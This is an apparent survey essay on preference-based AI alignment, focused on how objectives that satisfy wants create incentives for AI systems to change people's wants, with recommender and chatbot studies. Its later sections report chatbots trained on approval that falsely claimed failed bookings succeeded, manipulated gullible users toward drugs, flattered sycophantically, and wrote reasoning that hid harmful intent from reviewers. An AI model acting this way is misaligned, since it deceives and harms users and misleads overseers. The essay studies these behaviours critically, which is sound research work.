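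Gaps in a person's preferences are harder to handle when the AI has to act at once. If both applications are due tonight, Ruth can't be reached and the AI can send only one, her preferences don't determine which. Wang thinks it's fine to pick arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not in a case like the student's. The best the AI can do for Ruth may be to ask one of the schools for more time.

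### Giving people options

Asking for more time keeps both careers open. More generally, an AI can help people by giving them options and letting them choose. To make Freeman's diet drug, the AI mainly needs to know how bodies work. Freeman added that the AI also learns something about a person's preferences if they take the drug.

Vaniver replied that people torn between eating and looking good would also be torn about taking the drug, and mentioned that some people have strong ethical objections to vaccines. The drug also might not give people what they hoped for, because part of the pleasure of looking good is social, and Vaniver doubted that this pleasure would be the same if everybody had a perfect body.

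In the simplest utility model, a refused offer can't do the harm that Vaniver feared, because people can ignore an option they don't like. If *a* and *b* are the values of the old options and *c* is the value of the new one, then

max(a, b, c) ≥ max(a, b)

Now suppose an AI offers Carl direct brain stimulation that would keep him blissful for life. He values his ordinary life at 8 and a life of stimulation at 3, so he refuses. But he is bothered by the temptation from then on, which lowers the value of his ordinary life to 6. The inequality assumes that the old options keep their values, but the offer has lowered one of them.

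To decide whether to make an offer, then, the AI has to predict how hearing it will affect the person, which requires some of the psychology that Freeman hoped to avoid. Carl could help by saying in advance which kinds of offer he doesn't want, as some gamblers do when they ask casinos to turn them away, though this works only for temptations he can foresee.

Researchers have since turned the idea of giving people options into an objective that a machine can maximise. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an assistant should increase a person's ability to control their surroundings, or "empowerment", instead of guessing their goal. For example, a robot can clear every doorway for a wheelchair user without knowing which room they are heading for. A simplified version of the method worked in a user study with a difficult simulated remote-control task.

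*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) adds a proof that, under certain assumptions, empowering people guarantees them some minimum reward on average, provided the AI looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that the person has a reward function and pursues it with some noise. It therefore shows that an AI may not need to know someone's reward function to help them, but not that it could help someone who has none. Because the guarantee is an average over many possible goals, empowerment may also do little for someone with a particular goal, such as being left in peace.

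### Norms for a role

People whose job is to help others have rules about what they may offer. A doctor, for example, doesn't mention every drug a patient might be tempted to take. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that each AI system should likewise follow norms that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms.

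They use "preferentist" for the view that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents ought to, and that an AI should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. Besides pointing to incomplete preferences, they object that preferences derive from values. People judge options by values such as honesty or beauty, weigh those values against one another where they can, and only then arrive at a preference. Because a ranking leaves out the reasons for it, an AI that knows only that Ruth ranks the office job last can't tell whether she dislikes the work or the commute. It therefore can't guess what she would think of doing the same job from home.

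Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that people's answers may not mean what an AI takes them to mean. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes out copyrighted stories. The developer learns what users would enjoy, but not whether they think it would be right. The researchers suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. They also think that no single AI could maximise the combined preferences of humanity. The calculation would be too hard, no developer would have an incentive to build such a system, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power.

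In their account, a good assistant recognises that some choices are hard, and helps the user make an informed decision without treating either option as best. It doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. It may give the user's deeper values priority over a passing request, and it may refuse to harm other people. Such an assistant would tell Ruth what nurses earn and how many violin makers find work, but it wouldn't steer her toward either career. It would still have to learn her preferences, because it needs some idea of what she cares about to look up facts that are useful to her.

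*Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives another reason to look beyond preferences. If the only test of an AI is whether it satisfies the preferences people express, an AI that respects their agency can score the same as one that gets them to want whatever it provides. We can use norms to distinguish the two, because norms apply to the AI's methods as well as its results. For example, a norm of openness would require Vaniver's AI to tell Alice and Bob that each personal cookie used half the dough.

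A utility function can easily include this norm by giving a low number to any outcome in which the AI hid something, but that number would come from the norm and not from anything Alice or Bob prefers. A better argument for utility functions is that they are compact. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that a list of someone's separate comparisons would be enormous and would hardly help in a new situation. They also accept a single reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort.

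Norms can also conflict. Wang describes a system for allocating livers from dead donors. Sending livers farther gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but the longer journey adds risk for the recipient. Everyone may agree that fairness and survival both matter and still not know how many deaths a fairer system would be worth. An AI that follows both norms is in the same position as Ruth's assistant, except that it can't leave the choice to the patient.

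Norms written for humans may also depend on human limits. Letting everybody write to their member of parliament as often as they like does no harm, because writing letters takes time. An AI assistant following the same rule could send a million letters in a morning. So the AI has to understand what a norm is for, and that may be almost as hard as learning what people value.

The most obvious worry is that people won't agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that an AI could follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated, and that groups who disagree can each run their own AI as long as it has little effect on anyone else. They also expect people to agree on rules far more easily than on one ranking of all outcomes. This last point is convincing, since drivers with very different ideas of a good life share the same traffic rules. The appeal to hypothetical agreement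 is weaker, because somebody has to estimate what people would agree to, and a developer may do so in its own favour. Li warns that real negotiations could also make existing inequalities worse, because they depend on the social institutions a community has to support them.

### People who choose their ends

The norms of a good assistant don't determine what to do for someone whose goals are bad for them. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, compare what two models of a person imply for such cases. In the economic model, people are rational if their preferences are consistent and they choose suitable means to satisfy them. In a model based on Aristotle, rational people also choose good ends.

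One of their cases is Ebenezer, who works all day for money and neglects his friends and everything else. His preferences are consistent. An AI with the economic model would check that he isn't mistaken about what he wants, then help him get richer. An AI with the Aristotelian model would assume he is after something worth having, the right amount of money as part of a good life, and help him get it.

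Sherlock is an addict who, like Mimi, thinks he should stop but keeps using. The economic AI has to work out whether his words or his actions show his true preference. It might notice that he would like to lose his desire for the drug, which is a meta-preference, a preference about which wants to have. But Sparks and Wright object that nothing in the economic model gives this preference priority over the desire. The AI could make Sherlock just as consistent by helping him stop wanting to quit. The Aristotelian AI would go by his considered judgement and treat his drug use as weakness of will.

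The other two cases are closer to want curation. Carnegie gives a lot to charity because he thinks he should, but he hates doing it. The economic AI may find nothing to fix, while the Aristotelian AI might help him come to enjoy giving. Emma acts on whatever mood she is in. The economic AI would help her find out what she really prefers, and the Aristotelian AI would teach her what is worth wanting. A theory of the good life provides the measure that Vaniver's proposal lacked, but the AI's designers have to get that theory right.

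This is also the main objection to the approach. Reasonable people disagree about what makes a life good, and many would say Ebenezer has a right to be greedy as long as he hurts nobody else. Sparks and Wright reply that only humans can have human virtues, so an AI would have to keep learning from people about what is good for them. They admit this doesn't fully answer the charge of paternalism. They also consider a thinner theory, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, in which the AI defers to people unless they would harm others. That would protect Ebenezer's freedom, but the AI would then help him get richer, much as the economic AI would.

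A Kantian version gives more weight to the person's own decision. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, imagines someone who knows they need a medical treatment but refuses it because they are afraid of the pain. An AI that maximises preferences might conclude that they really want the treatment, and push or trick them into having it. If they strongly objected to being tricked, it would at best treat them like a child who won't take her medicine. A Kantian AI would assume they want to be well, but it wouldn't pretend they had agreed to the treatment. It would respect their refusal, and then help them with their fear.

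This seems right for a frightened patient, but it's harder to apply to Sherlock. His decision to quit is his own, and so is each decision to use the drug again. If the AI respects every voluntary choice, it can't stop him from using. If it respects only the choices he makes for good reasons, it has to judge his reasons. Wright gives the AI a way to treat people who know what they ought to do, but the AI would still need a way to recognise them.

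### What remains of Freeman's argument

Freeman was right that an AI can't help people without treating them as wanting some things more than others. Ruth's assistant has to treat her as preferring to get the grant, and even the Kantian AI has to treat the patient as preferring health to illness. But neither has to assign a number to every outcome or rank every pair of outcomes. In a narrow task such as booking Omar's lunch, a utility function may be the most convenient way to weigh risks, and it doesn't have to cover the rest of his life. The argument therefore supports giving an AI some ordering of outcomes in some situations, but not a complete utility function for each person.

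## Why a system built to satisfy wants may change them

An AI built to satisfy people's wants can raise its score either by getting people more of what they want or by getting them to want what it can easily supply. If its objective doesn't distinguish the two, the AI will do whichever scores better, even if its designer distrusts want curation and meant the AI to satisfy people's wants as they are.

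The streaming service changed its viewers' tastes on purpose. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that an AI can also change people's tastes when its designers care only about satisfying people.

### A model with changing wants

Researchers usually describe the task of a learning system with four ingredients: the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a fifth, the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects how the person rates the AI's actions, including tastes, beliefs and moods. In an assistance game, θ was a fixed fact about the person that the AI had to discover. Here it can change, and the AI can change it. The probability

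P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

says how likely it is that action *a*, taken when the world is in state *s* and the person in state θ, leads to a new state of the world s′ and a new state of the person θ′.

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, which rates every possible event, including events that happen while the person is in a different state. When Omar is sober, for instance, he may give a very low rating to the karaoke he will love by midnight. A natural way to choose between such ratings is to let the person who lives through each moment judge it, and to add up the results over a horizon of *H* steps:

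U = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + … + R_θ(H−1)(step H−1)

where θ₀ is the person's state at the start, θ₁ their state one step later, and so on. This is moment-by-moment satisfaction. A designer could instead go by the wants a person has at the start or the end, which raises problems of its own.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the main example, an AI can show a man called Bob a conspiracy video or do nothing. A video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he remains one as long as the videos keep coming. If the AI does nothing for a step, he goes back to his old self. His ratings are as follows:

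| | AI shows a video | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original wants | −100 | 10 |
| Bob's wants as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Over *H* steps, doing nothing yields 10*H*. Showing videos throughout yields −100 at the first step, which the original Bob judges, and 100 at each later step, which the new Bob judges, for a total of −100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200.

| Steps the AI plans for | Do nothing | Convert Bob |
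|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Once the AI plans for more than two steps, its best plan is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because that makes him easier to please. Nobody asked it to spread conspiracy theories, and its objective doesn't mention them.

If the AI asked Bob at the start to rate ten steps of videos, he would give them −1,000 in total. The sum includes only a tenth of that objection, because after the first step the AI scores its actions by Bob's changed wants.

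Adding the two Bobs' ratings also causes the same problem as when Freeman added Alice's utilities to another person's. Dividing all of the conspiracy theorist's ratings by ten would change none of his choices, but converting Bob would then yield −100 + 10(*H* − 1), which is always less than the 10*H* from leaving him alone. The AI would therefore leave him alone however far ahead it planned. The original result depends on treating a point of satisfaction as worth the same before and after the change.

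The sum can even favour a change that no version of the person wants. Carroll and colleagues give a numerical example that could describe an AI that gives Nina pep talks. In her ordinary mood, she rates being left alone at 5 and a pep talk at 0. A pep talk makes her elated, and she then rates being left alone at 25 and another pep talk at 20. In either mood, she would rather be left alone. But leaving her alone for three steps yields 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while giving her two pep talks and then leaving her alone for a step yields 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI keeps up the pep talks because Nina rates everything higher when she is elated.

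### Influence compared with what?

People's wants also change without any help from an AI. To say that an AI has influenced someone, Carroll and colleagues therefore compare what happens with an inaction baseline, which is how the person's wants would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Because that development is partly a matter of chance, the baseline is a set of probabilities for the different paths the person's wants could take. An AI's policy, its rule for choosing actions, influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

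P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | doing nothing)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person in this sense. In Bob's case, moment-by-moment satisfaction creates an influence incentive when the AI plans for three steps, but not when it plans for two.

This definition is broad. If Bob had a 3% chance of picking up conspiracy theories from his friends, an AI that changed that chance to 4% or 1% would be influencing him. The definition also covers accidental influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible. If its random actions happen to change people, that objective creates an influence incentive, even though the AI gains nothing from the change. Narrower definitions in earlier work would have treated this as a side effect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023)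 also distinguishes incentives from intent. Under its definition, a system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the reward the system receives in training, whether or not the system aims at the result.

An influence incentive isn't always bad. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa while an AI trainer considers nudging her to exercise. She rates the nudge at −100 when she is tired and at 100 once she is energised. All the numbers are the same as Bob's, so an AI that adds up satisfaction will nudge Diana for the same reason it converts Bob. Many people would object to what happens to Bob but be grateful for the nudge, and the numbers don't capture that difference.

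### Why planning further ahead favours changing people

Bob's numbers were chosen to make a point, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result, their Theorem 1. It covers a finite world without chance events, in which the person has two possible cognitive states, original and changed. The AI can bring about the change, and the change is permanent. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average satisfaction per step, in the very long run, if the AI follows policy π from world state *s* and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state of the world and s* its state just after the change. The theorem says that if there is a policy π for which

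r̄(π, s*, changed) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, original) > ε

where ε is a positive number and the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the person, then moment-by-moment satisfaction creates an influence incentive for every long enough horizon. In other words, if the AI could please the changed person even slightly more, on average, than it could ever please the person as they are, then an AI that plans far enough ahead will change them.

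The reason is that the AI pays for the change once and benefits from it at every later step. For Bob, converting him beats doing nothing by

(100*H* − 200) − 10*H* = 90*H* − 200

The 200 is a one-time loss, while the 90 is the difference between the two long-run averages, so the accumulated gain eventually exceeds the loss. The same holds for any case the theorem covers, because in a finite world without chance a fixed policy eventually enters a cycle, and the steps before the cycle don't affect the long-run average.

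Even a small difference in ratings can make converting Bob produce a higher total. If the new Bob rated each video at 10.1 instead of 100, the total would be higher with conversion after about 1,100 videos, or roughly three weeks for someone who watches 50 a day. The original Bob couldn't protect himself by objecting more strongly. If he rated the first video at −100,000 and the new Bob rated each later one at 100, converting him would still produce a higher total after about 1,100 videos.

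The theorem's condition would fail if Bob's original wants were at least as easy to satisfy as his new ones, and the AI would then have no such reason to convert him. But real people can change in countless ways, so it would be surprising if someone's present wants were the easiest to satisfy.

### Planning less far ahead

An AI that looks only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, so a designer might try to solve the problem by giving each action credit only for its immediate result during training. Carroll and colleagues find that how far ahead the AI looks matters in three ways, not all of which favour a short horizon.

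The AI's planning horizon limits what it can do to people. If it takes 20 conversations to wear down someone's resistance, an AI that plans for ten can't plan to do it. A short horizon also removes the incentive for some influence. In Bob's case, an AI that plans for two steps could convert him but would score lower if it did. Both effects are reasons to keep the horizon short. But an AI with a short horizon also doesn't account for the long-term downsides of influence, so it may change people when a more far-sighted AI wouldn't.

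Clickbait is an example of how satisfying a want can change it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a trusting reader gets 5 from an ordinary article and 8 from a clickbait headline. The first clickbait headline permanently disillusions the reader, so that clickbait is then worth 2 and an ordinary article 1. An AI that looks one step ahead always picks clickbait, and scores 8 + 9 × 2 = 26 over ten steps. Ordinary articles throughout would have scored 50. An AI that looks two steps ahead compares clickbait twice, worth 8 + 2 = 10, with an ordinary article followed by clickbait, worth 5 + 8 = 13, so it starts with the ordinary article. At the next step, it makes the same comparison and puts off the clickbait again. But if the reader were going to leave after the tenth article and the AI took that into account, it would make the last one clickbait.

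YouTube explored optimizing over longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon that prevents clickbait could also make slower strategies worthwhile, such as getting users addicted.

There may be no safe range of planning horizons, short or long. One of Carroll and colleagues' constructions can be illustrated by an AI that decides whether to get Carl hooked on a puzzle game. His evenings are otherwise worth 1 each. The first two sessions bore him and are worth −10 each, but then he is hooked, and the next sessions are worth 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. The AI has to commit to a choice at the start. If it plans for a single session, it can't hook him. With a horizon of two to five sessions it could, but the total value would be lower than if it left him alone. From six to 15 sessions the total is higher, and from 16 on it is lower again, because the horizon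 then includes enough of the sessions after he has tired of the game. Carroll and colleagues also construct a contrived case in which the best choice flips each time the horizon grows by one step.

### Recommender systems

The worry about recommender systems predates this model. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm designed to get clicks does best by changing users' preferences to make the users more predictable, since it can then reliably show them things they will click on. Russell added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage, calls the claim bold and surprising, and asks what evidence supports it. Russell's argument shows at most that such an algorithm could gain by changing people.

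In the 2024 model, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning maximises moment-by-moment satisfaction or something close to it. Its reward at each step is usually a click or time spent watching, which depends on the user's state of mind at that step. Even if every click came from a considered want rather than an impulse, the recommender could increase its reward by shifting users toward wants that produce more clicks.

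When Carroll and colleagues wrote, though, most working recommenders picked whichever item had the best predicted response and were not built to plan ahead. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already asked whether this kind of short-sighted training keeps a system from changing its users. They distinguish between an incentive that exists, one that training reveals to the system, and one that the system acts on. A short-sighted recommender could improve its accuracy by making its users more predictable, but if its training never connects today's recommendations with tomorrow's accuracy, that incentive stays hidden.

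The researchers tested this with a simple game that a system plays against its own previous move. Defecting instead of cooperating gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step. A system that maximizes only its present score should therefore always defect, and ordinary training almost always produced one that did. The researchers then trained groups of systems side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, a common tuning method. Many of these systems learned to cooperate, although each was still trained only on its score for the present step. Systems that happened to cooperate scored higher over time, because each cooperative move raised their score at the next step, and so they were copied.

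Another standard training method sometimes failed even without copying. A system trained this way mostly repeats its previous move, so cooperation usually follows cooperation, which earns 0, and defection usually follows defection, which earns −0.5. Cooperation can therefore appear to earn a higher immediate reward, even if the system gives no weight to future rewards. In three runs out of five, the system kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

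Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. They assumed that showing users a topic makes them more interested in it, and that users come back less often if the top story doesn't interest them. When they added the copying step, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, usually ending up as a single type. To prevent these effects, the researchers rotated the systems among separate copies of the environment, so that no system stayed to benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site. Because the simulation assumed that recommendations change users' interests, these results are weak evidence about real readers. But they do show that a technical change to training can make a recommender change its users more, even if its objective stays the same.

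The choice of what to predict can have a similar effect. In 2016, YouTube picked videos by how long it expected the user's whole session to last. Such a system chooses one video at a time, but it learns to predict from sessions in which an earlier version of the system chose the later videos. Engineers release the new version, collect its sessions, retrain the predictor, and repeat. Each round estimates how well the current policy does over a whole session and then improves on it, which is a standard method for long-term planning. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions and with good enough predictions, these rounds lead to the same policy as planning for the whole session from the start. In practice, predictions are noisy and user behaviour keeps shifting, so nobody can tell from this argument alone how close a real recommender gets to that policy.

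### Chatbots trained on approval

If each reply is one step, training a chatbot on human judgements of its replies is short-sighted, because the chatbot is rewarded only for how people rate the reply it has just given. It can still gain by influencing the rater, since flattery, a confident tone or a convenient omission may earn approval as easily as a better answer.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested training a model on approval from users themselves. They took a small language model that already had safety training, let it talk to simulated users, and trained it so that replies that got a thumbs up became more likely and those that got a thumbs down less likely. They then repeated the process with the resulting model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the conversations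 lasted only one or two turns.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight with a tool that always failed, and users tended to give a thumbs down when it admitted this. It learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The lie only gives the user a false belief, but the question about the weather is a rather pure case of want curation, because the chatbot can't supply the flight and tries to get the user to stop wanting one.

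In another setting, closer to Bob's, users weren't sure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. The simulation made those who went ahead enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because it assumes that the harmful choice always feels good at first. But it may feel good to some people, and a chatbot might not need many of them to learn the same behavior.

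In a therapy setting, Williams and colleagues split users into a gullible group, who rewarded the chatbot for encouraging habits such as drug use, and an independent group, who didn't. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints in their background and to encourage such habits only in them. A developer who looked at a random sample of its conversations could easily miss this. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often didn't detect it either.

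The researchers tried adding safety examples to the training, which improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but reduced the harm only a little. Having another language model filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes the chatbot then learned subtler manipulation. Language models played all of the users, so the experiments can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. But they do show that a common type of training can lead a chatbot to act on an incentive that the 2024 model only proves exists, even when nobody asks for manipulation.

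### Objections to the model

Some critics think the AI is right to convert Bob. If his ratings are correct, he puts up with one bad step and then enjoys himself for as long as the videos last. Carroll and colleagues answer that these critics are assuming that satisfaction adds up over time and that the old Bob's points can be compared with the new Bob's. They also doubt that ratings learned from people would be accurate enough for such a comparison.

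A rating below −100 might better reflect how much the original Bob hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, but it would not settle his conflict with the new Bob. The original Bob could rate the first video low enough to outweigh all the later ones. The new Bob could then inflate his own ratings, the original Bob could lower his again, and the two could keep voting strategically like this forever.

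One could argue that the new model is unnecessary, because an ordinary model could include Bob's state of mind in its description of the world and use a single reward function that takes it into account. Carroll and colleagues prove that any decision about how to score a whole history of events and changing wants can be written as an ordinary problem with one reward function, as long as the state includes the full history. But somebody has to make that decision first, and the ordinary model makes it easy to adopt moment-by-moment satisfaction without noticing that it is a choice.

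The inaction baseline is a weaker point, because a feed has to show something and it isn't clear what doing nothing would be. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* makes the difficulty look worse by reviewing evidence that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. Questions can also shape preferences, so an assistant that only asks Ruth which career she prefers may already have moved her away from the baseline. By the strict definition, nearly every useful AI influences people, so what matters in practice is the amount and kind of influence.

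Cognitive states also lump together changes that seem very different. Suppose Omar rates cycling highly because he thinks it is the fastest way to work. An AI tells him about a new tram, and his rating drops. In the model his reward function has changed, but he still wants to get to work quickly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to count a new belief as a new want, but they don't think current methods can reliably separate the two. Until they can, a measured "influence" on someone's wants may just be the effect of good information on their beliefs.

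The model has no direct way to represent meta-preferences either. Its reward functions rate actions and their results in the world, not changes in a person's state of mind. Mimi's wish to stop wanting heroin can appear only indirectly, as a high rating for whatever the AI does to help her quit. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people rate the changes themselves, which would make it easier to represent that Diana welcomes the change in her and Bob doesn't welcome the change in him.

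Work from 2026 addresses some of these gaps. *Constructive Alignment* divides wants into layers, from momentary urges through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values, and gives designers the job of keeping the development of these wants within safe bounds. This could help with Bob, since a video that feeds a passing curiosity would count differently from one that changes who he thinks he is. But designers would have to set the bounds, and the paper's standard is that wants develop coherently and that people endorse them on reflection. The new Bob might say that his wants meet this standard.

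*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a whole population instead of one user. It notes that developers can freeze wants either by adopting a fixed set of values as the target or by personalising an assistant to whatever its user seems to want now. It then studies how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the links between people and the differences among them. The links between people further complicate the inaction baseline, because Bob might still become a conspiracy theorist if an AI left him alone but converted all his friends.

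## Evidence that AI systems change what people want

*Constructive Alignment* opens with the claim that someone can go from liking a band to being obsessed with it after one weekend of YouTube recommendations. The paper cites no study for this. YouTube's records might show that the person played far more of the band's songs on Sunday than on Friday, but that alone couldn't prove that the recommendations changed what the person wanted. The feed may have offered little else, or the person may already have had a taste for that kind of music but never come across it.

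Suppose an app sends Omar videos about running for a month. At least five different things could change:

| What changes | In Omar's case | How researchers could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | He watches more of the videos, or goes for runs | Record what he does |
| Belief | He comes to think that running will help him sleep | Ask him what he expects |
| Taste | He enjoys running more than he used to | Ask him after each run how much he enjoyed it |
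| Craving | He gets restless without a run, whether or not he still enjoys running | Measure the urge and the enjoyment separately |
| Endorsement | On reflection, he is glad that he came to want this | Ask him before the month starts, and again long after it ends |

Each of these can change without the others. Omar might watch every video and never want to run, or run every day and wish he could stop. Much of the experimental evidence concerns political attitudes, which are harder to classify. Someone who turns against a minimum wage may have changed their mind about what it does to jobs, or may care less about low-paid workers than before.

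### A campaign that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform that tried to get its users to go to bed. For one week, between 1 and 5 a.m., it showed a randomly chosen group of users more videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. Compared with a control group, these users increased their late-night use by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

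The researchers think the platform's algorithm had been underestimating how much some users liked celebrities. It rarely showed them celebrity videos, so it had little data to correct the estimate. When the campaign made it show some, the users responded, and the algorithm kept recommending similar videos afterwards.

If this is right, people's behaviour changed because the algorithm discovered a taste they already had. Changes in the users' feeds support that explanation, but viewing data can't rule out that some people acquired a taste for celebrity videos during the campaign. The data also can't show how many of them were watching late at night while wishing they were asleep.

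### Political feeds

The worry that feeds turn people like Bob into conspiracy theorists is partly about long exposure, which is hard to study. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested short exposure in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in the United States. In the first three, people watched up to five real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each new one from four recommendations. For some people, two of the four shared the political slant of the video they had just watched, and for others, three did.

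The slanted menu reduced the share of liberal videos conservatives chose by 12 percentage points and increased the share liberals chose by 6 points. But people who clicked at random would have shown a shift of about 12 points, so the menu alone could explain the change.

The slanted menu hardly changed attitudes. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only two comparisons showed significant effects, of 0.03 and 0.05. The method could detect persuasion, because moderates' attitudes did depend on whether their first video was liberal or conservative. A fourth experiment showed some people increasingly extreme videos and also found no substantial effect. But the sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from years of watching. They also can't rule out effects on a small group of vulnerable people,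 and Bob could be one of them.

Experiments in people's own feeds have found small effects on how they feel about political opponents. In Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds for a week. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. Pushing these posts far down the feed made people 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and adding more of them made people 2.5 degrees colder. The posts also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but a survey the day after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. Because the survey took place so soon, we can't tell from it how long the warmth lasted.

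In a similar six-month experiment, Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. Most of the algorithms moved up or added posts that might bridge political divides, and one added news from reliable sources. On average, the algorithms reduced hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations, which would move the average person past about 1% of the others if scores follow a bell curve. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and reported somewhat worse experiences. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing or knowledge of the news.

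The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their usual feeds on their phones, which may have diluted the effect. People also took the last survey while the extension was still running. The result therefore shows that a different feed can keep people slightly less hostile while they use it, but not that they would stay less hostile after returning to their old feed.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

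Those two experiments tested feeds that researchers had designed, while Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own feed in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks.

People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. On the same bell curve, that moves the average person past about 5% of the others. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

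According to the researchers, this happens because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and they keep following these accounts when it is off. After the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't. So even if these users went back to the chronological feed, they wouldn't get their old feed back.

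This makes the inaction baseline hard to measure. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed during the 2020 election and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. But if people already followed accounts that the algorithm had suggested, switching it off would reveal only the effect it was still adding, and it could have changed their attitudes earlier.

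The evidence for this explanation is incomplete because the experiment didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. It compared people who had chosen the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, with people who had stayed on the default, and the two groups may respond differently for other reasons. The effect on attitudes also seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents. Following an activist could reflect a new taste or, as with the celebrity videos, an old one.

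### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

A feed can only choose among existing posts, but a chatbot can write whatever gets the best response. The experiments by Williams and colleagues are good evidence about what training on approval does to chatbots, but they used simulated users, so they can't show that anyone's wants changed.

Even in the simulation, the clearest cases of harm came from satisfying existing wants rather than changing them. In the therapy setting, the gullible users already had a strong desire to take drugs or steal, and the AI encouraged them. The smoking setting comes closer to shaping wants, because those users hadn't made up their minds.

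In another setting, the chatbot learned extreme sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy). When users asked political questions, it inferred their opinions from the wording and agreed strongly, however extreme the opinions were.

The main experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, but the researchers got the same kind of harmful behaviour from several models in Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest of which has 27 billion. They also let a trained chatbot reason in private before it replied. Its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer checking it for bad intentions would usually have found what looked like concern for the user.

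In theory, an AI that plans further ahead has more reason to change people. The researchers trained on conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and didn't produce much more harm than training on one or two steps. They attribute this to a weak training method. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

### What real users reward

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values.

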